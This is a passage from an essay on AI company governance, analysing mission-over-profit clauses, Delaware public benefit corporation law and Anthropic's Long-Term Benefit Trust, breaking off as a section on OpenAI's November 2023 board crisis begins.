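Balancing looks more sensible when the danger is small. If the chance of a $2 trillion disaster were one in a million, the expected damage would be $2 million, and a director who weighed that against the company's $10 billion would release the model. A strict rule against adding to the risk of disaster would still forbid the release and cost the company the $10 billion, which most people would find absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* raises the same problem for any fixed ranking of duties. Preventing harm usually seems more important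 than keeping a promise, but an important promise can outweigh a mild harm.

Balancing is a problem because directors choose the weights. At a risk of 1%, the expected damage is $20 billion, twice the expected profit. A director who wanted to release the model could still argue that the profit is nearly certain and the damage very unlikely, and cite the jobs at stake and the benefits to customers. It would be hard to prove that this weighing was improper. Under strict priority, a director who accepts that the mission requires waiting has nothing left to weigh, so the size of the profit can't excuse a release. This is the rule's main ethical advantage.

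This advantage disappears if the directors disagree about the facts. Suppose one group of testers puts the risk at 1%, which implies expected damage of $20 billion, and another puts it at 0.1%, which implies $2 billion. Both groups may sincerely put the mission first and still recommend opposite decisions. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) distinguishes someone who may well do the wrong thing because they cannot find out which act is right from someone for whom every available act is wrong. Ranking the mission above profit can help with a clash of duties but provides no information about how dangerous the model is.

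Directors can also agree on the risk but disagree about what the mission means. One might think benefiting humanity means avoiding catastrophe, and another that it means bringing better medicines to sick people sooner. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a single principle can produce conflicting duties. Its best-known example comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother in a Nazi camp must choose which of her two children will live. Putting her duty to her children before everything else would not help her choose, because she owes that duty to both.

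### When the mission needs the money

Managers, including OpenAI's, could also argue that the mission itself needs revenue. Profit and mission would then both be reasons to take the same risky act, so the clause would never apply. The investors' consent would still be valid, but it would not affect the decision.

This reasoning can be sincere and is sometimes correct. One way to test it is to ask what the managers would do if a donor offered them the $10 billion with no conditions. If they would then hold the model back, the release serves the mission only by raising money, and the good that money does has to outweigh the harm they expect the release to cause.

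The hypothetical company would have $7 billion left after paying its supplier, against expected damage of $20 billion. If it spent all $7 billion on safety, each dollar would have to prevent almost $3 of damage to offset the expected damage. Good safety research might do that, because the disasters it could prevent are so large. But if the company spent only $1 billion on safety and the rest on a bigger model, each safety dollar would have to prevent $20 of damage, or the company would have to show that the bigger model also made the public safer.

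The argument from revenue doesn't give investors any more to complain about, but it makes the clause matter less often. It is most persuasive when a company is short of money, which is also when managers have the strongest reasons to want it to be true.

### Can a warning make matters worse?

Informed consent requires investors to understand the warning, and their consent would be worth less if giving the warning encouraged the company to behave badly. Experiments on conflicts of interest give some reason to worry about both problems.

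In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied people who estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who could see the jars better. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high, and in one version of the experiment the people they advised knew this. People generally did not discount biased advice enough, even when they knew about the conflict. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased. Advisers who had disclosed their conflict felt morally entitled to exaggerate, and they had a strategic reason to do so if they expected their advice to be discounted.

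For example, suppose an adviser would overstate the value of a jar by $5 if he didn't disclose his conflict of interest. When he does disclose it, he overstates the value by $9, and his client, now suspicious, subtracts $2. Disclosure has left the client's estimate $7 too high instead of $5.

In a second paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined moral licence and strategic exaggeration in two studies and, in a third, examined when disclosure backfires. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

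Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps, and some suggest that feedback, penalties and social norms reduce its perverse effects. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the objection is reasonable, because a doctor with a financial interest in a treatment often believes in it, so patients have no obvious lie to detect.

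These experiments are weak evidence about whether AI investors understand what they sign. A venture capital firm has lawyers, can negotiate the terms and spreads its money over many companies, while a volunteer looking at a jar of coins has none of these protections. The warning in the experiments also disclosed an adviser's reason to mislead the client, whereas OpenAI warned investors that it might not pursue their profit. If that warning made managers feel freer to neglect investors, the public might benefit.

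A closer parallel would be a company that warns the public about catastrophic risks and then feels entitled to take them. The coin-jar results do not show that AI companies do this. If AI companies did, the public would be worse off than the clients in the experiments, who could at least lower their estimates, because people warned that a model might cause a disaster have no similar way to protect themselves.

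### Suppliers, lenders and employees

The investors' waiver doesn't cancel the company's debt to its supplier, even if the supplier knew all about the mission. In a similar case described by Owens, C has promised to lend a book to B, but A, who needs it more, persuades C to promise it to A instead. A knows that C can keep the new promise only by breaking the old one. Owens thinks the new promise still binds, because working out how to keep it is C's responsibility. A cloud provider can likewise expect payment without asking how its customer will raise the money.

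The supplier may even prefer the risky release, although it has no vote. Suppose the company has a 10% chance of failing to raise the missing $3 billion if it holds the model back. The supplier's expected loss is then $300 million. Suppose also that releasing the model carries a 1% chance of a disaster that leaves the supplier with nothing. The expected loss from that disaster is at most $50 million.

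Owens reports that Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson thought people face conflicting obligations of this kind only through some fault of their own, such as knowingly borrowing more than they can repay. Owens thinks blameless people can face them too. An AI company would struggle to claim it was blameless, because it knew when it signed the supply contract that it might have to shelve a model.

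These claims narrow the argument but don't defeat it, because investors' consent still removes the investors' own claim, and a company can reduce the others by applying Marcus's advice more widely. It could keep enough cash to survive a year without a new model, or pay its supplier extra for the right to postpone an order. Employees who own shares can sign the same clause as investors, as OpenAI's did, though they would still expect their wages. All of this costs money, and it would cost a lot for a company like Anthropic, which has computing commitments in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

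### The people who signed can change their minds

A clause that ranks the mission above profit is meant to protect other people, but it is an agreement between the company and its investors, so the investors can release the company from it. Hobbes thought nobody could be bound by a promise to himself, because "he that can bind, can release". Much the same is true of a company and its investors if nobody else has a say. Either can hold the other to the clause, but together they can drop it at any time.

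Some philosophers reject Hobbes's conclusion. Liberman, for instance, believes that certain vows irrevocably bind the person who makes them. A company might make a similar commitment to the public, but a successor could drop it, as with Amodei's promise on the day of Anthropic's listing.

Investors' consent cannot remove the conflict for good, because the clause can be rewritten. The possibility of a rewrite would narrow the argument from consent rather than defeat it if someone outside the deal, with no reason to want the money, could block changes.

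The invented company could easily lose the clause. Its managers hold the model back and look for $3 billion to pay the supplier. New investors offer the money on condition that profit and the mission rank equally. The existing investors agree because their shares will be worth more, and the managers agree because the alternative is default. Nobody has broken a promise or deceived anyone. The model is still unreleased and carries the same 1% risk, but the company is now allowed to weigh that risk against $10 billion.

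## Public benefit corporation charters, 2013 to 2025

The invented company's new investors asked for an equal ranking close to what Delaware law gives every public benefit corporation (PBC). Delaware introduced the form in August 2013. Directors of a PBC do not have to put either stockholders or the public first.

### What the statute requires

A PBC's charter must identify at least one specific public benefit and state in its heading that the company is a PBC. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. This definition is broad. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) gives the examples of an egg producer that promises ethical treatment of animals and a fast-food chain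 that promises healthy, affordable meals.

Section 365 requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. The second category includes people whom an AI model might harm, whatever benefit the charter names, so even an AI company that had promised only cheaper education would have to consider them. But the section doesn't rank or weight the three interests.

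Under section 365(b), directors satisfy their fiduciary duties in such a decision if they are informed and disinterested and the decision is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose the directors of the invented company read the testers' estimate of a 1% risk of a $2 trillion disaster and hold the model back. In an ordinary corporation, directors who admitted giving up $10 billion for the public's sake could be sued. In a PBC they are almost certainly safe, because many sensible people would approve of the decision.

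If the directors read the same report and release the model, they can cite the profit, the benefit to customers and the 99% chance that nothing terrible happens. Some sensible people would probably approve of that decision too. The charter therefore lets the directors sacrifice profit but doesn't require them to, because their duty is to weigh the interests and the statute protects a wide range of results.

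The requirement to be informed constrains directors more, because they would risk losing the protection if they released the model without asking what the testers had found.

The requirement to be disinterested places little limit on directors who own stock. Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would also do so in an ordinary corporation. This rule makes sense where directors work for stockholders, because owning stock gives them the same aims. In a PBC, owning stock ties directors to one of the three interests they are supposed to balance. A director who owned 2% of the hypothetical company would gain roughly $200 million from the release and could still count as disinterested.

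Section 365(c) also limits directors' personal liability. Corporate charters commonly spare directors from paying damages for careless mistakes, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. If a director has no conflict of interest, a failure to balance the required interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". A company that wanted its directors to risk damages for neglecting the public interest could therefore write a stricter rule into its charter.

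### A report that the board writes about itself

At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted the named benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Under Section 366, the statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did.

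The board chooses the objectives and standards, then assesses the company against them. An AI company could measure its progress by the number of safety papers it publishes, and report good progress in a year when it released a model that its own testers thought dangerous. The charter or bylaws may require outside certification or a public report, but the statute requires neither, so the people at risk may never see the company's statement.

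### Who may sue

Directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to a person merely because that person would gain from the public benefit or suffer from the company's conduct. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, gives the example of a company whose charter promises to support a city's economy. The city cannot sue if the company does nothing to help it.

Only stockholders can enforce the balancing requirement, and section 367 requires them to own at least 2% of the outstanding shares together. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. The $2 million threshold is lower for any such company worth more than $100 million.

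| Company | Value of 2% of the shares | Holding needed to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted, worth $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Listed, worth $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $2 million |
| Listed, worth $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |

At $83 a share, $2 million is 24,097 shares. The first row uses the valuation that Chen and Mezzanotti report for Anthropic in June 2026, when it was still private. At that time, only its very largest investors, or a large coalition of smaller ones, could have sued over the balance. Listing cut the threshold by a factor of almost ten thousand, and a well-funded safety group could now afford the shares needed to sue.

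Such a group would still have to meet the ordinary conditions for suits on a company's behalf and get past the protection for informed, disinterested directors. Dammann also points out that neglecting the public often costs stockholders nothing, so there may be no damages to collect. The group's best hope would be to sue before the release for a court order stopping the decision.

In *The Punctilio of Humanity*, Latsonas (2026) argues that Delaware's attorney general could in principle also intervene. The PBC provisions give the office no such role. The attorney general has a clearer role at OpenAI because a charity still controls the company.

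### The first ruling on the balance

The Delaware Court of Chancery issued the first Delaware ruling on the duties of PBC directors in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* The case involved MPower Financing, a private PBC that needed capital. Two existing investors offered it convertible debt. Converting the debt into stock would raise their holding from about 25% of the company to nearly 85%. One of the investors had two representatives on the board, so the board had an independent committee negotiate the deal. Other stockholders sued the committee's members for accepting the deal and the investors for helping them.

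Gadinis's example of Twitter rested on the *Revlon* rule, named after a 1986 case, which requires directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation to seek the best price reasonably available. The law firm Sidley, in *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), explains that the court separated two parts of the rule. It held that the duty to maximize the price cannot apply to a PBC, because that duty contradicts the balancing duty. It suggested that the rule's closer judicial scrutiny of the sale might still apply, and that the committee would have survived it, but did not need to decide.

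The Court of Chancery dismissed the claims under section 365(b). Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, report that the court read the "ordinary, sound judgment" test as ruling out only corporate waste, a very low bar for directors to clear. They explain that the plaintiffs failed because they did not challenge how the committee had balanced the three interests. Their main complaint was that the committee had not properly checked the market for better offers, which concerns just one of those interests, the stockholders' money.

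The ruling helps directors who want to turn down a rich but reckless buyer. Another law firm, Wachtell Lipton (2026), concluded that PBC directors "can and must balance" the three interests. "Can" has much better support than "must", because the court protected directors from investors who wanted more money and was not asked whether directors who pursue more profit must also protect the public. Latsonas was still mostly right when he wrote a month later that Delaware's courts had not yet defined what the balance requires.

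### Joining and leaving

In 2013 an ordinary Delaware corporation needed the votes of 90% of its outstanding shares to become a public benefit corporation. Delaware lowered this to two-thirds in 2015 and to a simple majority in 2020, according to Dammann. The 2020 act removed the special voting requirement, so the general rule for charter amendments now applies.

The act also changed the rule on lawsuits. In the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), section 367 was headed "Derivative suits", which are suits stockholders bring on the company's behalf. The current section applies the ownership threshold to all suits, including those stockholders bring for themselves.

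A company can stop being a public benefit corporation as easily as it can become one. The board proposes an amendment that deletes the public benefit from the charter, and holders of a majority of the outstanding shares approve it. Requiring the board to propose the amendment is a weak safeguard, since the stockholders elect the board and can usually replace it.

Dammann explains that the more profit a PBC gives up for its mission, the more attractive it becomes to a buyer who plans to abandon that mission. Suppose a PBC gives up $1 billion of profit a year for the public's sake, and the market values similar companies at 20 times their annual profit. A buyer who gained control could convert it into an ordinary corporation, stop giving up that profit and own a company worth about $20 billion more.

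One AI company, Elon Musk's xAI, has given up its public benefit status, and it did so without a takeover. It incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", as quoted in The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Nevada law required a yearly assessment and a published report. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* describes state records, found by CNBC, showing that xAI gave up the status in May 2024. A summary of CNBC's findings on Dailymotion adds that xAI never published an impact report.

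Hardly anyone noticed that xAI had dropped its public benefit corporation status. In May 2025, a year after the change, Musk's lawyer was still calling xAI a public benefit corporation in court filings against OpenAI. The same month, Fortune (2025) listed it as one, and Altman cited xAI and Anthropic as proof that the form had become standard for companies like his. xAI's exit suggests that a company can drop the status without much public backlash, at least while it is private, but it doesn't test Delaware's rules because xAI was subject to Nevada law.

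OpenAI became a Delaware public benefit corporation in October 2025, with special charter terms on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI were then the two leading AI developers with that status.

### What researchers have found

Investors seem willing to fund public benefit corporations (PBCs). *The Future or Fancy* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) identified 295 Delaware PBCs that together raised more than $2.5 billion in early-stage investment between 2013 and 2019. Much of the money came from ordinary, profit-seeking venture capital firms. The rounds were slightly smaller than those of comparable companies, and PBCs that sold to consumers raised more on average than other PBCs. The paper suggests that this might be a sign of "purpose washing", the use of a social mission mainly as advertising, though it also discusses other explanations.

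Chen and Mezzanotti had far more data, covering over 6,000 PBCs registered in Delaware by the end of 2024. Among startups founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of other companies. The gap shrank to 2.9 percentage points, which is still large, when they excluded companies that had converted and compared startups founded in the same year. Contrary to the earlier study, they found that venture-backed PBCs received investments similar in size to those other companies received. Investors in these PBCs also did at least as well when they sold.

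They think the form helps founders with a mission to find investors who share it. Venture firms that had raised funds with a social purpose were more likely to invest in PBCs, and such investment fell in states that restricted public pension funds from considering social purposes. This is good evidence that some investors care about the label, but weaker evidence that the label changes what companies do. If PBC directors often gave up large profits to benefit the public, investors in PBCs should have done worse on average, unless the form also attracted better companies or helped them in other ways.

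Dammann looked at the charters themselves. He compared those of the 19 PBCs that had been publicly traded by the end of 2023 with the charters of 340 ordinary corporations of similar size and time on the market. (Two of the PBCs lacked the financial data needed for matching.)

| Protection for the mission | Listed PBCs that had it, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| A supermajority vote to drop PBC status | 4 |
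| Classes of common stock with unequal votes | 9 |
| Either of these two | 11 |
| Certification by B Lab, a nonprofit that rates companies' social impact | 12 |
| Any of these three | 16 |
| Terms that make it easier to sue over the public benefit | 0 |

Of the 15 companies without a supermajority rule for their PBC status, 13 had one for other parts of their charters, so their lawyers knew how to write one. Dammann attributes the omission to inexperience with PBCs, because most of the law firms had taken only one PBC public and those with more experience used more protections. He concludes that legislators should wait while companies experiment.

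His count of 16 is generous to the companies because, as he acknowledges, certification covers only a company's past record, and unequal voting protects the mission only while the founders believe in it. The zero in the last row is harder to dismiss. PBC charters did as much as ordinary ones to weaken stockholder lawsuits, even though only stockholders can enforce the balance.

Researchers know much less about the reports to stockholders. Delaware does not require companies to publish them, so outsiders have no complete set to study.

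### Anthropic's stated benefit

Anthropic has been a Delaware PBC since 2021. By October 2023 its charter committed it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were the company's outside lawyers. Simmerman also co-wrote the favorable account of the MPower ruling.

This purpose is more specific than xAI's, which did not mention AI. A director who wants to delay releasing a risky model could cite the words "responsibly" and "long-term", since a catastrophe could outweigh many years of profit. But developing advanced AI is also part of the benefit. A director who wants to release the model could argue that humanity needs its medical discoveries, or that a company that falls behind cannot develop anything responsibly. According to the lawyers, the founders believed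 a version of the second argument.

The wording also provides no measure of success. Experts told the Associated Press (via Boston 25 News) that Anthropic's structure gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Kreps added that people inside the Silicon Valley bubble might not know which questions to ask.

### Freedom to act, or a shield for any choice

Defenders of the public benefit corporation can fairly say that it lets a director give up profit for safety without pretending that she did it for the stockholders. Chen and Mezzanotti admit that the form's commitment is imperfect, but they compare it with an ordinary corporation, where a sincere founder can promise less and directors risk more by keeping the promise. By that comparison the form is an improvement, and the MPower ruling has made it safer to rely on.

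Critics worry about less sincere directors. Greg Curtis runs the Holdfast Collective, the nonprofit shareholder of Patagonia, a clothing company and well-known PBC. He told Latsonas that the form can slip into "greenwashing completely", with boards citing whichever of their aims suits them. The business judgment rule already gives directors of ordinary corporations much of this freedom, but a PBC's directors have more interests to cite.

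Whether the protection helps the public also depends on the duty a company starts with. Goldblatt argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for companies that begin with a duty to make money and want permission to do some good. OpenAI began with a duty to its mission and adopted the form to make room for profit. The rule that protects a cautious board at an ordinary company would also protect OpenAI's board when it moved toward profit. The invented company made the same move when it replaced strict priority with balancing, which left its directors freer to release the model.

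Goldblatt's objection applies less to Anthropic, which never had a strict priority to give up. Anthropic's difficulty is that the statute protects cautious and reckless directors on nearly the same terms, so a great deal depends on who chooses them. Stockholders do by default, and Anthropic's lawyers designed the Trust to change that.

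## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as designed in 2023

Stockholders of a PBC may be unable to win a lawsuit against cautious directors, but they can replace those directors. If the directors of the invented company hold back the model that carries a 1% risk of a $2 trillion disaster, stockholders who want the extra $10 billion can vote in a new board at the next election. The statute would probably protect the new directors if they released the model.

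Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust because a public benefit corporation's charter permits directors to protect the public but gives them little reason to. Directors still depend on stockholders for their seats and often receive shares as pay, as Anthropic pointed out in its 2023 announcement.

The Trust consisted of five people with no financial stake in Anthropic, who held a special class of stock that let them elect and remove some of the directors. Stockholders kept the right to sue, and Anthropic did not say it would stop paying directors in shares. A director elected by the Trust might therefore still profit from approving a risky release, but ordinary stockholders could not vote her out for refusing.

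Anthropic expected the Trust to stay out of daily business and concentrate on extreme events. For instance, the Trust could make sure that the company's leaders had good reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks, even if a competitor reached the market first. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that a company earns more the longer it has the best model on sale, but its researchers become more confident that a model is safe the longer they test it.

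### A trust without beneficiaries

Most trusts hold property for particular people, but Delaware also allows purpose trusts, which trustees manage to achieve a purpose. Anthropic's outside lawyers, Morley and colleagues, chose this form and gave the Trust the same purpose as the company. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects.

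The trustees therefore have a balancing duty much like the directors'. They are not required to put safety first, and a reader of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an online post about the company's charter, wondered whether they had a duty to ensure that Anthropic made a profit. Trustees of the invented company could decide in good faith that a 1% risk was acceptable, though they would gain nothing from the release, unlike a director who owned shares.

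Anthropic has changed its mission once. Its 2021 certificate of incorporation, the company's founding charter, committed it to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", as Willison (2026) noticed. Later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. The newer wording slightly helps a cautious trustee, because a product can bring technological improvement this year and still not be worth its risks over fifty years.

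### How the trustees are chosen

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviews. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety; Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, a global health charity; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, a charity; and Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair.

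Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors. They serve renewable one-year terms, so each trustee regularly needs the support of the others. They must also consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. Morley and his co-authors compare the arrangement to the board of a nonprofit hospital.

This arrangement protects the trustees better from investors than from the company's managers. Investors cannot vote a trustee out, but managers selected the original trustees and have a say, though no veto, in choosing each new one. A chief executive who wanted agreeable trustees could go a long way toward getting them over several years just by recommending such people.

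### From one director to a majority

The Trust's power over the board comes from Class T stock, which Anthropic created in 2023 when it completed its Series C. The stock carried almost no claim on the company's profits but allowed the Trust to elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three. Investors in that round and later ones received the right to elect a director of their own.

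The Trust would gain the right to elect a majority of the board on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The Trust became entitled to elect two directors in July 2024 and three, a majority, that November, which implies that the board had made that determination by about March.

Because of the funding milestone, investors lost control of the board sooner as they put in more money. This suits the Trust's purpose, since a company with more money can build more dangerous models. Anthropic also wanted to keep governance simple while it was small and to have time to correct mistakes in an experimental structure.

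Even with a majority, the trustees cannot order the board to hold back a model. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains based on the 2026 prospectus. They can only elect directors who might do these things and remove directors who don't.

### What the trustees can find out

The Class T stock entitles the trustees to advance notice of some major decisions. From July 2024, for example, Anthropic had to give them five calendar days to intervene before it sold or transferred stock carrying at least half of all votes. A separate agreement lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their work. Anthropic may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or when the cost of a request would clearly exceed its potential value to the Trust.

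Those exceptions are reasonable, but the trustees need to know what to ask for. A trustee of the invented company who had not heard about the testers' 1% estimate might not know to demand the full report, and might learn about the risk only after the release, when replacing the directors would no longer help.

### The failsafe

Anthropic's lawyers provided three ways to make major changes to the Trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, because after that they would be negotiating with directors they controlled. The third way was the failsafe, which did not need the trustees' consent.

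Anthropic did not say in 2023 how large a majority of stockholders the failsafe required. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website about AI companies' safety practices, obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware in June 2024. He quoted the thresholds in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could meet them by voting in separate groups or all together, and the thresholds rose a year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

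| Who votes | Needed before November 2025 | Needed from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| *Separate votes, all three required:* | | |
| Founders, with their voting common stock | More than 50% | 75% |
| Series A investors, from the first main funding round | More than 50% | 50% |
| Other investors with voting preferred stock | More than 50% | 75% |
| *Or one combined vote:* | | |
| All voting stock except the Trust's | 75% | 85% |

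The 85% figure is correct, but it makes the failsafe sound harder to use than it was. Suppose a company has 100 votes, of which founders hold 30, Series A investors 10, other preferred investors 40 and employees 20. Under the earlier rules, 16 founders' votes, 6 Series A votes and 21 votes from the other investors would have been enough, a total of 43, which is well short of a supermajority. Under the later rules, the separate votes would require 58.

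The founders of this company could also block any change. Without them, the other stockholders would have at most 70 votes, too few for the combined vote under either set of rules. The separate votes also require the founders' agreement. As long as the founders support the Trust, the failsafe is therefore less dangerous to it than it looks. If founders and investors both wanted to weaken the Trust, perhaps because a cautious board was threatening the company's survival, the trustees could not rely on either group to protect them.

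Changing the Trust's role in the certificate also required the approval of at least 75% of the board, according to Stein-Perlman, who warned that he was no expert in corporate law. This would strongly protect the Trust if it had elected three of five directors, because four would have to approve the change. At least two of the Trust's own directors would therefore have to agree, and the trustees could remove any who seemed likely to.

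The Trust has to fill its seats to benefit from the 75% rule. For a time after May 2024, the board had four members, and the Trust had elected only one of them. If the rule counted sitting directors, the other three could have reached 75% without that director's vote.

The thresholds applied to Anthropic as a private company. Its 2026 prospectus set out five classes of common stock, including the Trust's Class T and one that gave the founders 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters.

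### Was the Trust powerless?

A few weeks before he obtained the certificate, Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that the public had no good evidence that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had not published the Trust Agreement, the contract that governs the trustees. It also had not disclosed how large a majority the failsafe required or who held the votes. A few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might have had enough votes to end the Trust on their own.

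He also thought stockholders might never need to use this power, because trustees who expected to lose their role might avoid provoking them. He took the secrecy as evidence too, arguing that publishing a few percentages would do Anthropic very little harm unless they were embarrassing.

In an early reply, Zachary Brown suggested that Anthropic might be hiding strong terms rather than weak ones, because details of a powerful Trust could frighten investors who wanted a predictable company. Stein-Perlman answered that Anthropic did not seem worried about giving that impression, since Dario Amodei had told interviewers that the Trust alarmed some investors. Brown's explanation is possible, but it would apply mainly to future investors, because large existing ones had presumably read the terms.

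Another commenter, Cullen, agreed that Anthropic should publish more but thought "powerless" was a huge overstatement. He would call the Trust powerless only if investors could trivially prevent it from overriding their financial interests, for instance by a simple majority vote, and he put the chance of that below 5%. He compared the Trust to the American president, who has real power even though Congress can override a veto.

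Cullen's definition doesn't cover all of Stein-Perlman's worry. A president who faces a united and hostile two-thirds of Congress has the veto on paper but cannot use it successfully. A third commenter, Larks, compared the Trust to OpenAI's board, which had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he returned within days. Ozzie Gooen thought that few boards work well in extreme cases and that outsiders usually can't tell which ones will, so people should expect little from the Trust until they have good evidence.

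The certificate addressed part of the objection. A simple majority of all votes could change the Trust only if it was spread across the right groups and the board agreed. Israel said that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares, and the certificate excluded non-voting preferred stock from every threshold. Stein-Perlman later wrote that he tentatively found the thresholds "super reasonable", but he could not work out from public information how many votes each investor held, so it remains unclear who could meet them.

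He had also worried about a clause that lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough, enforce the Trust. It sounded to him like a way around the trustees. Someone later told him that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the rules. Another commenter, Campbell Hutcheson, explained that a purpose trust needs such a clause because it has no beneficiaries who can sue the trustees, as grandchildren can with an ordinary trust.

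The explanation is convincing, but the choice of enforcers still favors investors. If the trustees kept reckless directors in office, the people at risk could not sue under this clause. Large stockholders, however, could sue the trustees for replacing directors who wanted to release a profitable model, claiming that they had neglected the balance. The stockholders would probably lose, since the Trust's purpose includes the public's interests, but the trustees would still know that they were much more likely to be sued for too much caution than for too little.

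The largest remaining gap was the Trust Agreement, which Stein-Perlman kept asking Anthropic to publish or at least show to someone he trusted. Morley and his co-authors had written that all the main documents use the same amendment procedures, which suggests that the agreement contains no easier way to make amendments. Because they designed the Trust, their statement is weaker evidence than the text itself.

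### Appointments and vacancies before the listing

The Trust was supposed to elect its first director in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the appointment of Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, until May 2024, the same month as Stein-Perlman's essay. Anthropic did not explain the delay. The company had planned to expand the board to five directors, but Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy left at the same time, so it stayed at four. On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman welcomed the appointment but wished that someone focused on safety had replaced Muehlhauser.

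The trustees were also slow to use their larger powers. They had the right to elect a majority of the board from November 2024, but their appointees did not form one until 2026, when they appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The Trust had then elected four of Anthropic's seven directors: Kreps, Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and, by elimination, Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The others were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

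For more than a year, the Trust did not fully use its power to appoint directors. The trustees may have been looking for excellent candidates, and a poor director could do harm for years. But if a dangerous model had been ready in early 2025, they would have had to find and appoint directors before they could rely on a majority of the board.

The Trust also had trouble keeping its own seats filled.

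| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic announces the first trustees | 5 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves over a potential conflict of interest | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves and joins the US government's AI Safety Institute | 3 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 |
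| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve, joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves to become an Anthropic executive | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joins | 4 |

Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security, joined between the second and third departures. The Trust has apparently not had five trustees since Matheny left.

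In Stein-Perlman's view, Matheny and Christiano were the two AI safety experts in the original group. Their successors come from other fields. Anthropic presented Cuéllar's appointment as a response to AI's growing role in geopolitics and emphasized Bernanke's knowledge of economic disruption. Stubbs has spent his career weighing uncertain evidence, which is useful when testers disagree about a risk. But in 2023 Anthropic listed AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, and none of the four trustees in office in October 2026 had made a career in it. This matters because trustees who have to request information need to know which test results would be worrying.

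Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Cuéllar left after about seven months as a trustee to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he had gone easy on the company, but the rule against owning shares, which is meant to keep trustees from profiting when Anthropic does, offers little protection if a trustee can hope for an executive job there. His seat was still empty in late October, a few weeks before the listing.

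## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

In November 2023, two months after Anthropic announced its Trust, OpenAI's directors came into open conflict with the company's investors. The nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, as it had the legal right to do. Five days later he had his job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. Anthropic's trustees have not yet had such a conflict with its investors.

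### Five days

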